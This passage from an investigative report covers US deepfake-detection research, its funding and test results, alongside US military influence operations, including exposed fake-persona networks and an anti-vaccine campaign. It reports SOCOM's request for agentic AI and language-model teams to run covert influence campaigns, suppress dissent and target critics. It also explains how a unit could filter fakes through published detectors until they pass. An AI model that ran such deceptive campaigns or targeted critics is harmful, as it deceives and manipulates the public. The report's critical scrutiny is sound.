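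The remaining area, challenge curation, existed to make trouble for the others. Its teams had to deliver state-of-the-art falsifications on a regular schedule and write threat models, which are descriptions of what an adversary could do with present and expected technology. DARPA chose five organizations to lead them:

- NVIDIA, the chipmaker, would provide media generation algorithms and advice on the effects of faster hardware.
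- Google, listed together with the reseller Carahsoft, would advise on threats to large internet platforms.
- New York University would provide a link to media organizations.
- Accenture Federal Services would assess how well the system suited the State Department's Global Engagement Center.
- Systems & Technology Research, a defense contractor, would also work on threats and challenge problems.

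SemaFor is thus a documented case of a government paying for fakes to help it detect them. Under the plan in Turek's briefing, DARPA limited the risk by having the challenge teams collect their manipulations from "the public state-of-the-art", so the plan didn't depend on inventing secret ways to forge. The threat models are more sensitive because Turek wanted them to show how detectors could make a forger's work harder, and a forger could use the same analysis to find what to fix.

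The program also somewhat supports the earlier point that detection research doesn't need an operational deception unit. DARPA got its fakes from companies and a university, and the plan didn't call for material from a psychological operations group.

### Money and intended users

The Congressional Research Service gave yearly figures for both programs in a 2020 briefing and updated them in 2023. The update lists a request of $18 million for fiscal 2024, $4 million less than the fiscal 2023 appropriation, which was therefore about $22 million.

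| Fiscal year | Media Forensics | Semantic Forensics | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $17.5 million | not yet started | received |
| 2020 | $5.3 million | $9.7 million | received |
| 2021 | final year, no figure | $17.6 million | planned |
| 2023 | ended | about $22 million | appropriated |
| 2024 | ended | $18 million | requested |

These figures add up to about $90 million, but the briefings report only $32.5 million of that as received. The true total for the two programs was probably higher, because the briefings give no figures for Media Forensics before fiscal 2019 or for Semantic Forensics in fiscal 2022. The $7.2 million contract with PAR, for example, dates from 2016.

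The intended users were mostly inside government. The Congressional Research Service expected Media Forensics technology to go to "operational commands and the intelligence community". Turek's briefing showed an intelligence analyst and a law enforcement agent receiving the results of Semantic Forensics. He also asked bidders for the prototype to show that they had put DARPA technology into operational use at the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

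The Global Engagement Center, the most prominent civilian user in the plans, lost its legal authority three months after the program ended. None of these papers shows that an agency adopted the finished system.

### What happened to the detection work after 2024

DARPA began handing its deepfake defense work to outsiders before its Semantic Forensics program closed. DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) announced a catalog of open-source tools from the program. By then, the program and its predecessor had produced "hundreds of analytics and methods". The agency also launched AI FORCE, a series of public contests to build models that detect AI-made images.

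The contests are narrower than the program they came from. Contestants must separate fully synthetic images from authentic ones, including authentic images edited without AI. They don't have to compare an image with a caption, identify its maker or judge the intent. Photographs in which AI has changed only one face fit neither category, although an operation to discredit a real person might well use them.

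In March 2025 the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, took over the contests. DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) says the institute will announce the results and award research grants at academic conferences. The announcement describes a handover rather than a follow-on DARPA program.

The handover makes the testing of detectors somewhat more credible, because the institute specializes in testing products and its parent organization, unlike the Defense Department, has no influence unit. But the contests measure only how well the models work, not whether agencies use them even-handedly.

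DARPA also looked for commercial buyers. In slides from late 2024, DARPA (2024) described a partnership with a major news outlet and a company working with Hollywood, but named neither. Aptima, a longtime developer of behavioral technology for the Defense Department, later won a contract to find markets for the tools and build prototypes that work outside classified settings. Biometric Update reported the award but not its value. It also says Aptima led the program's testing, which DARPA had assigned to PAR in 2021, so either the role changed hands or one account is wrong.

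### The 2022 request for deepfakes

SOCOM was interested in using AI for influence work before it requested deepfakes. In 2020 its commander, General Richard Clarke, said it would need AI and machine learning for information operations, as Biddle recounts. That year SOCOM's science and technology directorate also published an open call for ideas on subjects ranging from night vision to offensive hacking.

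In October 2022 the directorate added a section on military information support operations (MISO). The Intercept reported the change in March 2023 in *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* and posted the document. SOCOM didn't respond to its request for comment.

In the amended text, SOCOM (2023) asked for technology for "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns". The context strongly suggests that this means technology for running disinformation campaigns rather than stopping them, because the section belongs to a chapter on "effects" that special operations forces want to inflict, next to directed-energy weapons and offensive hacking.

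SOCOM makes three requests in the section. It wanted to gather material from social media and local media to shape its messages. It wanted a "next generation" of deepfake "or other similar technology" to generate messages and influence operations through "non-traditional channels", a phrase it didn't explain. It also wanted to take over internet-connected devices to learn what messages the "local populace" might accept. The deepfakes were for use against "peer/near peer" opponents, which in US military writing usually means China and Russia. The mention of the populace suggests that the influence work as a whole, at least, was aimed at civilians as well as enemy soldiers.

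The deepfake entry in SOCOM's call contains no sum and no promise of a contract. A company answered the call with a quad chart, a four-panel summary. If SOCOM was interested, it invited a white paper of up to five pages with a rough cost estimate. The Intercept went further than the document when it opened its report by stating that SOCOM "is gearing up to conduct" deception campaigns with deepfake videos.

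SOCOM was also asking for research rather than a finished product. It wanted proposals between levels 2 and 6 on the nine-level scale that US agencies use to rate how mature a technology is. Level 2 is a concept that may not have been shown to work, and level 6 is normally a prototype tested in realistic conditions.

The entry was more than idle curiosity, because SOCOM wrote that the technologies it sought had to reach its operators within five to seven years. Counted from the amendment, that period ends between late 2027 and late 2029. The call stayed open until December 31, 2025, so companies had more than three years to respond to the deepfake entry. If no SOCOM deepfake tool has come to light yet, this schedule alone could explain why.

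### The 2024 request for people who don't exist

The next request came from Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the part of SOCOM that runs its most secret missions. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024) describes the request, an entry in a 76-page wish list. JSOC wanted to create online profiles of people who look like unique individuals but don't exist. Each profile would include several facial expressions and photographs good enough for a government identity document. JSOC also wanted audio and "selfie video" with matching false backgrounds, and the result had to be "undetectable by social media algorithms".

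JSOC's stated purpose was to gather information from public online forums. That is spying under a false identity rather than an influence operation, because the invented person can read a forum without trying to persuade anyone, though nothing technical would prevent someone from using the same profile to post propaganda later. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the technology has no legitimate use besides deception. This use does deceive people about who is in the forum, but realistic invented faces can also be used honestly, to train detectors. JSOC's demand for faces that platforms would not detect is therefore better evidence of intent to deceive than the technology itself.

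Of the three requests, this one conflicts most directly with the government's detection work. JSOC wanted faces that would escape detection, and it expressed interest in software like StyleGAN, a face generator NVIDIA released in 2019. StyleGAN belongs to the same family as the generator that produced the mismatched earrings in DARPA's example. In the same year as JSOC's list, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the same department, asked companies to help it combat deepfakes.

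NVIDIA's appearance on both sides is less suspicious than it looks. DARPA chose the company to supply generation algorithms to Semantic Forensics, and JSOC cited one of its products as an example of what it wanted. But NVIDIA had released StyleGAN publicly, and a popular website used it to show visitors invented faces, so JSOC could have learned about it without DARPA's program.

### The 2025 request for AI agents

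In August 2025 Biddle reported on a newer SOCOM list, which still included deepfakes and added automated influence campaigns. SOCOM wanted to increase the scale of influence operations with "agentic" AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps with little human instruction, or with teams of language models that have specialized roles.

The system would repeatedly collect posts from the internet, analyze the situation and respond with messages that served the military's objectives. SOCOM also wanted it to "suppress dissenting arguments" and to produce source material that others could cite in support of friendly arguments. That wording could cover either an accurate fact sheet or an invented news article. Before releasing a campaign, planners would test it on simulated individuals and groups, and eventually on models of entire societies.

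In the same request, SOCOM also wanted the program to get into the "profiles, networks, and systems" of anyone trying to counter or discredit its messages, and to use what it found to write messages aimed at that person or group. A foreign journalist who ran a SOCOM video through one of DARPA's published detectors and reported that it was fake would fit this description. The passages Biddle quotes don't mention journalists or fact-checkers, but they don't exclude them either. If SOCOM built the system as described, it could target the people best placed to use the government's detectors on the government's own deepfakes.

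This time SOCOM replied through its spokesman, Dan Lessard, who confirmed that the command was pursuing "cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities". He said that the department's framework for responsible AI required human oversight and decision-making, and that SOCOM's internet operations complied with US law and policy and didn't target the American public.

Lessard's reply covers supervision and the audience, but not whether the messages would be true, whether readers would know who sent them, or whether SOCOM had bought anything. His assurance about human decisions is also hard to reconcile with SOCOM's reason for wanting the system, which was that the online environment moves too fast for its people to keep up. An officer could exercise some oversight by approving a campaign's themes each morning before software writes the posts. Reading every post before it goes out would provide much more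 oversight, but would sacrifice most of the speed that SOCOM wanted.

### What the money shows about the influence side

None of The Intercept's three reports on these requests identifies a contract that SOCOM or JSOC awarded for the deepfakes, the invented people or the AI agents. Such requests often lead to no contract, because no company offers a good idea or because priorities change. But the command does much of its work in secret, so the lack of a reported contract is weak evidence that none exists.

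Even unclassified contracts can be hard to track. DARPA's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2024), a public award notice dated December 10, 2024, covers a contract with Systems & Technology Research that began on August 7, 2020. The notice may be a late reposting, and DARPA had named the company as a participant in 2021. But anyone relying on the notice alone would have learned of the contract more than four years after the award, when the program was already over.

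Influence budgets are even harder to interpret. SOCOM's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) has a research line for military information support operations, with $10.7 million in fiscal 2010, $4.2 million in 2011 and $3.0 million in 2012. In a later budget paper, SOCOM assigned the full 2012 amount to a broadcasting system. The related work included aircraft transmitters that send radio and television signals deep into hostile territory. The research line excludes salaries and the cost of running operations, and figures from when SOCOM was still funding broadcast systems are a poor guide to what it now spends on online influence work.

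More recent papers show that the work continues but don't give its cost. In slides from May, SOCOM (2025) listed MISO media production and printing among its information systems. Undated SOCOM contracting slides list the center for online influence work, the Joint MISO Web Operations Center, among the headquarters offices that SOCOM's contracts support. In 2023 the DoD Inspector General recommended that the Pentagon's policy office decide how to fund the center's core, so that funding was apparently still uncertain five years after the center opened.

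The public version of that evaluation has many redactions. An earlier DoD Inspector General advisory on the same center also has redacted passages, marked with codes for the rule that protects military plans and operations. Readers can learn that the center has an implementation plan from March 2018, but not what it spends on AI.

Published budgets are therefore a poor basis for comparing what the US spends on detecting deepfakes with what it spends on producing them. DARPA's detection programs have about $90 million in published figures and the purchase requests for deepfake tools have none, but that difference reflects what agencies publish as much as what they do. An AI tool for influence work could be funded through a general research account, a software contract or a classified budget without the word "deepfake" appearing anywhere.

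Agencies can also use synthetic media without issuing a purchase request. US Central Command's network of fake accounts, which Meta and Twitter removed in 2022 before SOCOM amended its call that October, included AI-made profile pictures. Free software could produce such pictures. Purchase requests are therefore poor evidence of what the military uses, since SOCOM may never have received what it requested and other commands may have used synthetic media without a request.

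### Whether detection research reached the influence units

US defenses would lose the most credibility if influence units used the government's own detectors to perfect their fakes. None of the published plans, budgets or requests described here records a transfer of detectors to those units, but they show that one would be easy and could leave no public trace.

JSOC wants undetectable personas, and a contractor can't honestly promise that a face will escape the platforms' algorithms without testing it against detectors of some kind. The platforms keep their detectors private, so published ones are the natural substitute, and DARPA has put a catalog of them online. The contractor could download them without asking DARPA, and the download wouldn't appear in any budget or contract.

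SOCOM may also have a more direct route to Media Forensics technology, as one of the "operational commands" that were due to receive it. The Congressional Research Service doesn't name those commands. SOCOM would have a good defensive reason to want the technology. The Intercept notes that the command had earlier sought technology to detect campaigns that use deepfakes, and its headquarters has since encountered AI-made hoaxes.

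Even a signed agreement to give SOCOM a DARPA detector wouldn't show how SOCOM would use it, because the same software could help an analyst check a suspicious video or a propagandist improve a fake one. That would take records of which files SOCOM's staff ran through the detector and what they did with the results. If such records exist, they are probably classified, like much of the Inspector General's work on the web operations center.

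## What tests of deepfake detectors show

The Defense Department keeps most of its use of detectors secret, but some evidence of how well they work is public. DARPA published numerical targets for Semantic Forensics before the program began. The company that ran the program's tests has since described some of the results, and independent researchers have tested three of the detectors on political fakes from social media.

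### DARPA's targets and what they would mean in use

DARPA planned the program in three phases of 18, 18 and 12 months. Detectors had to catch 80% of fakes at a false alarm rate of 10% in the first phase, 85% at 8% in the second, and 90% at 5% in the third. The material would also get harder, moving from single news articles to collections of technical documents.

DARPA's 2019 baseline for existing image detectors was an 80% detection rate with a 10% false alarm rate, while people caught about 60% of deepfakes. The program first had to match the detectors' baseline on stories that combine text, pictures, audio and video, and then improve on it. For images alone, the first target was modest because existing detectors already met it.

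If fakes were rare, most of the items flagged by even a detector that met the final target would be genuine. Suppose an agency checks 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are fake. The detector would flag 900 of the fakes and 4,950 of the 99,000 genuine items, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

| Phase | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
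|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 800 | 9,900 | 7% |
| 2 | 85% | 8% | 850 | 7,920 | 10% |
| 3 | 90% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |

If detection stayed at 90%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the flags to be right. For nine in ten to be right, it would have to fall to about 0.1%, one-fiftieth of DARPA's final target.

Such a detector could still be useful. Program manager Matt Turek compared these tools to spam filtering, according to GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*. An analyst who looks only at flagged items would examine 5,850 instead of 100,000 and still see 90% of the fakes. But a government that publicly denounced every flagged item as a forgery would be wrong about more than five in six of them.

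The analyst also has to decide which of the 5,850 items to examine first. DARPA wanted software to rank items by how malicious they were, with a final target of 85% accuracy. To score that ranking, someone has to decide beforehand how malicious each test item is, so the score partly measures agreement with those judgments.

### What Semantic Forensics achieved

DARPA does not appear to have published final scores to compare with these targets. The fullest public account comes from Aptima, which led the program's testing, according to Biometric Update. *Human-AI Collaboration for Synthetic Media Detection in Training and Operations* (Cassani, Davinroy and colleagues, 2025) summarizes more than 100 test tasks. Laura Cassani led the testing.

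The detectors did well on synthetic audio and on images made entirely by AI, although the paper gives no figures for either. They caught only 47% of images altered by "paste splicing", in which a forger inserts part of another picture. On average they detected 71% of deepfake videos, and they did worse on material from newer generators. The hardest task was combining clues from several media.

That last result is the most disappointing, because the program was meant to catch inconsistencies between media. The detectors did best on clear traces in the signal itself, which are an older kind of evidence.

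Cassani and colleagues report the 71% figure without a false alarm rate, so it doesn't show that the program missed its 90% target. A detector that catches 71% of fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine videos might catch 90% if someone lowered the cutoff until it wrongly flagged 5%. A detector that already wrongly flags 20% is far from the target. *Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace*, by Cassani and Bautista, also covers 111 of the program's tasks, but its abstract contains no scores.

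People did worse than the software on most tasks. In a study with more than 300 participants, they judged manipulated images correctly about two-thirds of the time and AI-written text 48% of the time, slightly below chance. A mediocre detector can therefore still outperform an unaided analyst.

Aptima also tried early versions with military, police and newsroom users, who cared more about explanations than about accuracy or speed. Some designs merged the results of several detectors into one score, as DARPA had asked, which confused users when the detectors disagreed. They preferred to see separate results. Users often didn't know which detector suited a file, so they ran all of them, though each extra detector adds false alarms.

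*Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), which Turek co-authored, reports the program's most impressive published score, from an experiment with NVIDIA. Before NVIDIA released its image generator StyleGAN3, the program's teams tried to detect the generator's images without training on any of them or knowing how it was designed. They achieved an AUC ("area under the curve") above 0.99. On this measure, which BitMind also used for its detector, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

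This is good evidence that a detector can sometimes recognize images from a generator that is new to it. But StyleGAN3 had public predecessors, which may have left similar traces, and the laboratory test did not include images that had passed through social networks. NVIDIA also helped by delaying StyleGAN3's release until the detectors were ready, and both became public on the same day. A covert unit with its own generator would have no reason to cooperate like this.

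Christodorescu and colleagues also describe detectors that learn from about an hour of authentic video how one person moves their head and face. These detectors can tell that person from an impersonator or a deepfake. They suit a government that wants to protect its own leaders, because it has plenty of footage of them. It has less reason to build one for a foreign general it might want to impersonate.

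### What NIST has measured

NIST is a more independent tester than a DARPA contractor because it belongs to the Commerce Department and conducts no influence operations. It ran annual evaluations for DARPA's earlier Media Forensics program from 2016 to 2020, according to Guan and Fiscus's *Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Overview Talk*. NIST's more recent results are mostly about text.

In a pilot study that began in April 2024, some teams submitted AI-written summaries of news articles and others submitted detectors. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, report that text from a few generators could evade most detectors, though a few detectors could catch text from almost every generator. The detectors improved over three rounds, but some of the improvement may have come from weaker teams leaving, since the number of outside teams submitting detectors fell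 from 11 to 8 to 6.

NIST has also tested two image detectors trained only on fakes from older generators. One did poorly on fakes from newer generators and the other did well (Guan, Zhang and Horan, 2024, *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*). Detectors therefore often fail on unfamiliar generators, but not always, and a buyer can't tell from a detector's laboratory score whether it will fail.

NIST describes its larger tests of image and audio detection as "upcoming", and lists October 2026 as the launch date for its new text and watermark tests. NIST's *GenAI* page on deepfakes describes a harder benchmark that has no scores yet. It starts with pictures of invented people, swaps their faces or bodies or changes the setting, and adds alterations designed to fool detectors.

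America's AI Action Plan, a federal policy document, recommends that NIST consider turning a related project into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark, according to NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* page. A voluntary benchmark would help police and courts choose a detector, but it wouldn't require the Defense Department to submit its own detectors.

### Tests on media from real circulation

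Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that people shared on social media in 2024, made the gap between laboratory scores and real use widely known. According to Miyachi and Uys's summary, open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. A detector that loses half of a nearly perfect AUC does no better than random guessing. Both the detectors and the fakes have changed since then, so newer tests are a better guide.

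The most relevant one for judging the government's work is by Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?* The Purdue University researchers used 232 images and 173 videos about politics, mostly American, which people had posted between 2018 and September 2025. Hired annotators and subject experts decided which were fake. The researchers then ran academic detectors, commercial services, general AI models and three detectors from Semantic Forensics on them, without adjusting any for the task. These are some of the AUC scores:

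| Detector | Type | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | general AI model | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Reality Defender | commercial | 0.96 | not tested |
| AI or Not | commercial | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Hive Moderation | commercial | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| SRM | academic, best on images | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| PG-FDD | academic, best on videos | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| KitwareDetector | Semantic Forensics | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| CNNDetection | Semantic Forensics | 0.43 | 0.66 |
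| GANattribution | Semantic Forensics | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The government-funded detectors did very badly. KitwareDetector missed more than 99% of the fake images and every fake video. GANattribution had an AUC of 0.30, which means it usually gave genuine images a higher fake score than fake ones.

These results are weak evidence of how well the program's best software works. Lin and colleagues tested only three of its many detectors. They note that developers had built these detectors to catch particular kinds of fake and may have stopped updating them when the program ended. An agency may also have newer versions that outsiders can't test. The results do show that a journalist who downloads one of these three and trusts its verdict will be badly misled.

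The commercial services were much better on images. Lin and colleagues publish each service's accuracy and the share of fakes it accepted as real, and the false alarm counts here are calculated from those figures. AI or Not caught 176 of 200 fake images and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 genuine ones, which is close to DARPA's final target. On video, it caught 117 of 141 fakes but wrongly flagged 19 of 32 genuine videos, a false alarm rate of 59%, so an agency could not rely on its image results when choosing a video detector.

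The test included only 32 genuine images, too few to establish whether any detector's false alarm rate is low enough for large-scale use. Even a detector that made no false alarms on all 32 could plausibly have a true rate of almost 9% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, it would flag about 8,800 genuine items in the example of 100,000 items.

Accuracy is also a poor measure because so few of the items were genuine. A program that labeled everything fake would be right on 86% of the images and 82% of the videos, and no commercial service did better than that on video. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98%, and four of the services tested scored below 65% on images.

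GPT-5's high score may overstate how well it would detect new fakes. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid AI models did well partly because they can search for information online. If so, GPT-5 may have found a fact-check of a well-known fake instead of noticing anything wrong with the picture. That works for old fakes, but it wouldn't work on the first day of a new covert operation, before anyone has published a fact-check.

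Newer tests still find a large gap between how detectors perform on benchmarks and on clips from the internet. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues ran eight detectors on clips they collected from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. All eight did worse than on their usual benchmarks, and LAA-Net's accuracy fell from 99% to 69%. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey, lists a detector with an AUC of around 99% on controlled datasets and 80–81% on a dataset containing fakes from the internet.

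*How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (2026) reports tests of 23 versions of published detectors on 2.6 million images from 291 generators. No version was best across all the datasets, so an agency can't pick one free detector and expect it to be the best choice everywhere.

### Why scores fall outside the laboratory

A detector learns whatever best separates the fakes in its training data from the genuine items. This may be a pattern that one generator leaves in the pixels. A new generator may leave a different or fainter pattern, so the detector has little basis for recognizing the new fakes.

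Detection accuracy also depends on how the deepfake was made. In Yang and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 94% for DeepFaceLab, which generates only the face region, but 79–82% for two methods that generate the face and background together. Images made the second way have fewer mismatches between face and background.

Ordinary sharing also hides evidence of forgery. Social networks shrink and compress files, and users add captions, stickers and filters. One detector that Yang and colleagues tested was 99.8% accurate on clean material but 65.8% accurate after they added watermarks. A forger doesn't need technical skill to benefit, because a fake will pick up such changes as people forward it.

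Detectors can also mistake genuine media for fakes. Standard datasets contain many sharp portraits of celebrities, whereas Lin and colleagues' political images were mostly low-resolution copies from social media. A detector trained on few such copies can mistake their oddities for signs of forgery. Yang and colleagues found that heavy use of a face-brightening filter raised one detector's false alarm rate from 22% to 35%, so the detector may flag selfies that people edited with no intent to deceive.

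Yang and colleagues' detectors became about 10 percentage points more accurate on unfamiliar data after training on a newer and more varied collection. But a research program with an end date is a poor way to maintain a detector, because it can't keep supplying new fakes. New training material helps least against a generator that a government keeps to itself, because nobody outside the government can collect samples of its output until an operation that used it is exposed.

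### Would a government detector flag its own side's fakes?

A detector cannot directly determine which government made a file. If American and Russian operators used the same public face generator, a detector should flag their fake faces about equally often. None of the published material on Semantic Forensics describes an exemption for American fakes.

A detector can give one-sided results even if its developers treat all countries identically. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes from any source, and a US influence unit has a copy. The unit makes 100 versions of a video, runs them through the detector and releases one of the roughly 10 that pass. The detector will miss the American video but still catch 90% of Russian fakes.

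Publishing the code lets outsiders look for an explicit exemption for the government's own fakes and run the detector on any file they like, including exposed American fakes. DARPA's public catalog makes some of this possible. But most of a modern detector consists of numbers learned in training, and someone reading the code would not see a blind spot in them. The agency may also run a different version from the one it published, with a different cutoff.

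Independent testing can reveal blind spots that someone reading the code would miss. DARPA barred the evaluation team from building detectors for the program because of an "inherent conflict of interest". That rule keeps a contractor from grading its own work, but it doesn't address the Defense Department's interest in keeping its own fakes undetected.

A direct test of a detector's even-handedness would compare how often it catches fakes from the government's own operations and fakes from its adversaries, matched for subject, quality, compression and age. Testers would need about 200 fakes from each group to have an 80% chance of noticing a difference between detection rates of 90% and 80%. Collecting that many confirmed American fakes would be difficult, so testers might have to imitate known American methods, and the result would then depend on how good the imitations were.

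None of the tests described above made such a comparison. Lin and colleagues come closest to an outside audit, because they ran government-funded detectors on real political media that the government did not choose. Their database also records who made or shared each item, so researchers could extend it to compare sources. But it contains mainly English-language and American incidents, whereas US influence operations target foreign audiences.

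Those audiences may also have the weakest tools for detecting fakes. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak of the human rights group WITNESS report that detectors continue to underperform in real use and have problems with fairness and accessibility. They are particularly concerned about regions with few resources. A fake made by the US government in a language that detectors handle poorly could go unnoticed even if no one in the government had arranged for detectors to miss it.

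An agency with a fair detector could still withhold what it finds, so someone would also have to test its analysts. In a blind trial, an outside body would send them an unlabeled mix of genuine items, fakes that appear to serve an adversary, and fakes that appear to serve the United States. The agency would agree beforehand to give a verdict on every item by a deadline. The testers could then count missing and late verdicts as well as wrong ones.

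A trial like this would expose analysts who hesitate to accuse their own side, but it would be less likely to expose an order to stay silent. Suppose an analyst found a suspicious video and asked the influence command about it. If the video was the command's own, the command could ask the agency not to publish anything. It would not claim the testers' fakes, so the agency could pass the trial and still suppress its findings about real operations. To rule that out, an investigator would need access to the agency's unpublished verdicts and the command's records of what it had released.

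## What exposed US military operations show

The US military keeps the records of its influence commands secret, so outsiders learn about specific operations mostly when platforms, researchers or reporters expose them. Since 2022 they have exposed a network of fake personas, some with AI-generated faces; a campaign against Chinese vaccines that used fake accounts; and several US-funded news sites, at least two of which appear to use AI-generated material. None of these investigations, the latest from June 2026, reports a deepfake of a real person.

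### The network that Twitter and Meta removed

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that promoted US interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. They gave part of the data to Graphika, a company that maps online communities, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group. *Unheard Voice* (2022), the resulting study, covers 299,566 tweets by 146 Twitter accounts, along with 39 Facebook profiles, 16 Facebook pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts.

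Some of the 146 Twitter accounts were genuine accounts of the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, a set of foreign-language news sites that SOCOM started in 2008 and that named the military as their sponsor. The researchers sorted the covert accounts into four groups by audience, which include 69 of the Twitter accounts: 30 aimed at the Arabic-speaking Middle East, 21 at Iran, 12 at Central Asia and 6 at Afghanistan.

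The covert accounts lied mainly about who ran them. They posed as locals and ran sham news outlets, one of which, Dariche News, told Iranian readers that it was independent and unaffiliated with any organization. Much of the material they shared was real, including translated press releases from US embassies, articles copied from the BBC's Russian service and reports by Amnesty International.

Other posts were much less defensible. In March 2022, one covert account tweeted that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. It linked to a video on a news site that openly names US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East and Central Asia, as its sponsor. A related article on a sister site quoted an Afghan official and a nurse, who made the same claim without proof.

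Some of the invented people had AI-made faces, although the researchers don't say how many. Face generators of that period usually put the eyes in the same place in every picture, so the researchers laid one profile picture over two generated faces from elsewhere and found that the eyes lined up. They also looked for blurred backgrounds and glitches around the teeth and ears. Other accounts used photographs altered without AI. One combined a man's torso from a 2012 fashion blog with a new face and background, and another used a doctored photograph of a Puerto Rican actor.

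One AI-made face also helped link the network to the military. A Facebook page called "Discoverer" in Arabic, which posed as an Iraqi man, used the same face as a Twitter account of the same name. Archived copies show that until about May 2021 the Twitter account had a different picture, a Florida location and a statement that it belonged to Central Command, so someone had apparently turned an openly military account into an invented person.

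Hardly anyone responded to the covert accounts. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. Two Facebook videos got hundreds of thousands of views, but one of them was a news clip about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data declared a connection to the US military. Hiding the sponsor didn't produce a large audience, but that doesn't prove that openness works better, because some of the open accounts had been around for much longer.

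### How firmly the network leads to the Pentagon

Graphika and the Stanford researchers did not name an operator. Renée DiResta, who co-wrote their study, and her colleague John Perrino explain why in *U.S. Influence Operations* (2022). The fake personas had shared links to Central Command's websites, but anyone can share a link, and DiResta and Perrino found no strong evidence that the same people ran the personas and the websites. The timing of the posts hinted at a US operator, since activity usually peaked between noon and 6 p.m. GMT, which is morning and early afternoon on the US East Coast.

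Three months later, Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) went further and attributed the network to "individuals associated with the US military". A platform can see where its users log in from, so its attribution deserves more weight than one based on public posts. But Meta named no command and didn't publish the technical evidence. By Meta's count, the Facebook pages had about 22,000 followers and the Instagram accounts about 12,000, and the network spent about $2,500 on Facebook ads.

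The most specific evidence came out in 2024, when Reuters reported on an internal document from X (formerly Twitter). X had used internet addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 fake accounts to Central Command and its contractors in Tampa, Florida. A senior defense official also told Reuters that the Stanford researchers had flagged some of the accounts that the Pentagon was already reviewing. The link to the US military is therefore firm, and the link to Central Command is strong, though the latter depends on a document the public can't read and on unnamed officials.

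The network's covert accounts were active between 2017 and 2022, and DARPA's Semantic Forensics program started in 2020. For about two years, the Defense Department was paying for research on detecting fake faces while people linked to the military were using them on foreign audiences. None of the published reports suggests that DARPA's researchers knew about the network or credits a government detector with finding it. Meta found the part on its platforms through an internal investigation of suspicious behavior, after its automated systems had disabled some of the accounts.

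### The Pentagon review

In September 2022 Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's policy chief, told military commands to review their online influence work (DiResta, *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, 2026). They had until the following month to account for their activities (The Washington Times, 2022). DiResta writes that the worry extended beyond false claims, because fake people and manipulated platforms could damage American credibility even when the information was true.

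Policy and doctrine discouraged falsehoods, but no specific rule required psychological operations to be truthful, according to The Washington Post's *Pentagon opens sweeping review of clandestine psychological operations*. Pentagon spokesman Pat Ryder would neither confirm nor deny that the accounts were the military's. But he defended the practice, according to AFP's *Is the Pentagon using Twitter for disinformation?* (2022), saying that the military might want to influence adversaries' thinking with information that was "not truthful" and citing deception in World War II.

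His example doesn't fit the exposed network very well. The kind of wartime deception he cited misleads enemy commanders about where an attack will come, but these accounts addressed ordinary people in countries the United States was not at war with, such as Kazakhstan and Iraq.

A senior defense official quoted in AlterNet's *Pentagon demands audit of fake social media accounts used in psychological operations* (2022) thought giving up clandestine work online would be unwise, but wanted stronger policy on it. Judging by that remark, at least some of the people behind the review wanted to control covert operations better rather than end them.

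### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

The most damaging operation on record is the one Reuters exposed on June 14, 2024, in an investigation TimesLIVE reprinted as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*. Reuters describes fake accounts, slogans and crude memes, and doesn't report that any of them were AI-made. The case is still relevant to deepfakes because it shows how the military chose, approved and supervised a deception aimed at civilians, and fakes that are better and easier to make would not by themselves change that process.

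The campaign began in spring 2020, when China was offering masks, test kits and later vaccines to poorer countries. Accounts posing as Filipinos told readers in Tagalog not to trust any of it. Former US military officials described the operation to Reuters, which then found at least 300 matching accounts on X. Almost all were created in summer 2020 and used a slogan meaning "China is the virus". One post called Chinese protective equipment, masks and vaccines fake. China's Sinovac vaccine proved less effective than the leading American ones, but the World Health Organization approved it.

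Central Command ran its own version in Central Asia and the Middle East, exploiting a dispute over whether Islamic law forbids vaccines containing pork gelatin. One post stated that China was distributing a vaccine made of pork gelatin. Sinovac said its vaccine contained no pork material.

#### Approval and objections

General Jonathan Braga, who commanded special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed his superiors for the campaign. The US embassy in a country at peace previously had to approve any psychological operations there. But in 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat, which let commanders bypass the State Department. Congress also explicitly authorized clandestine influence operations outside war zones that year.

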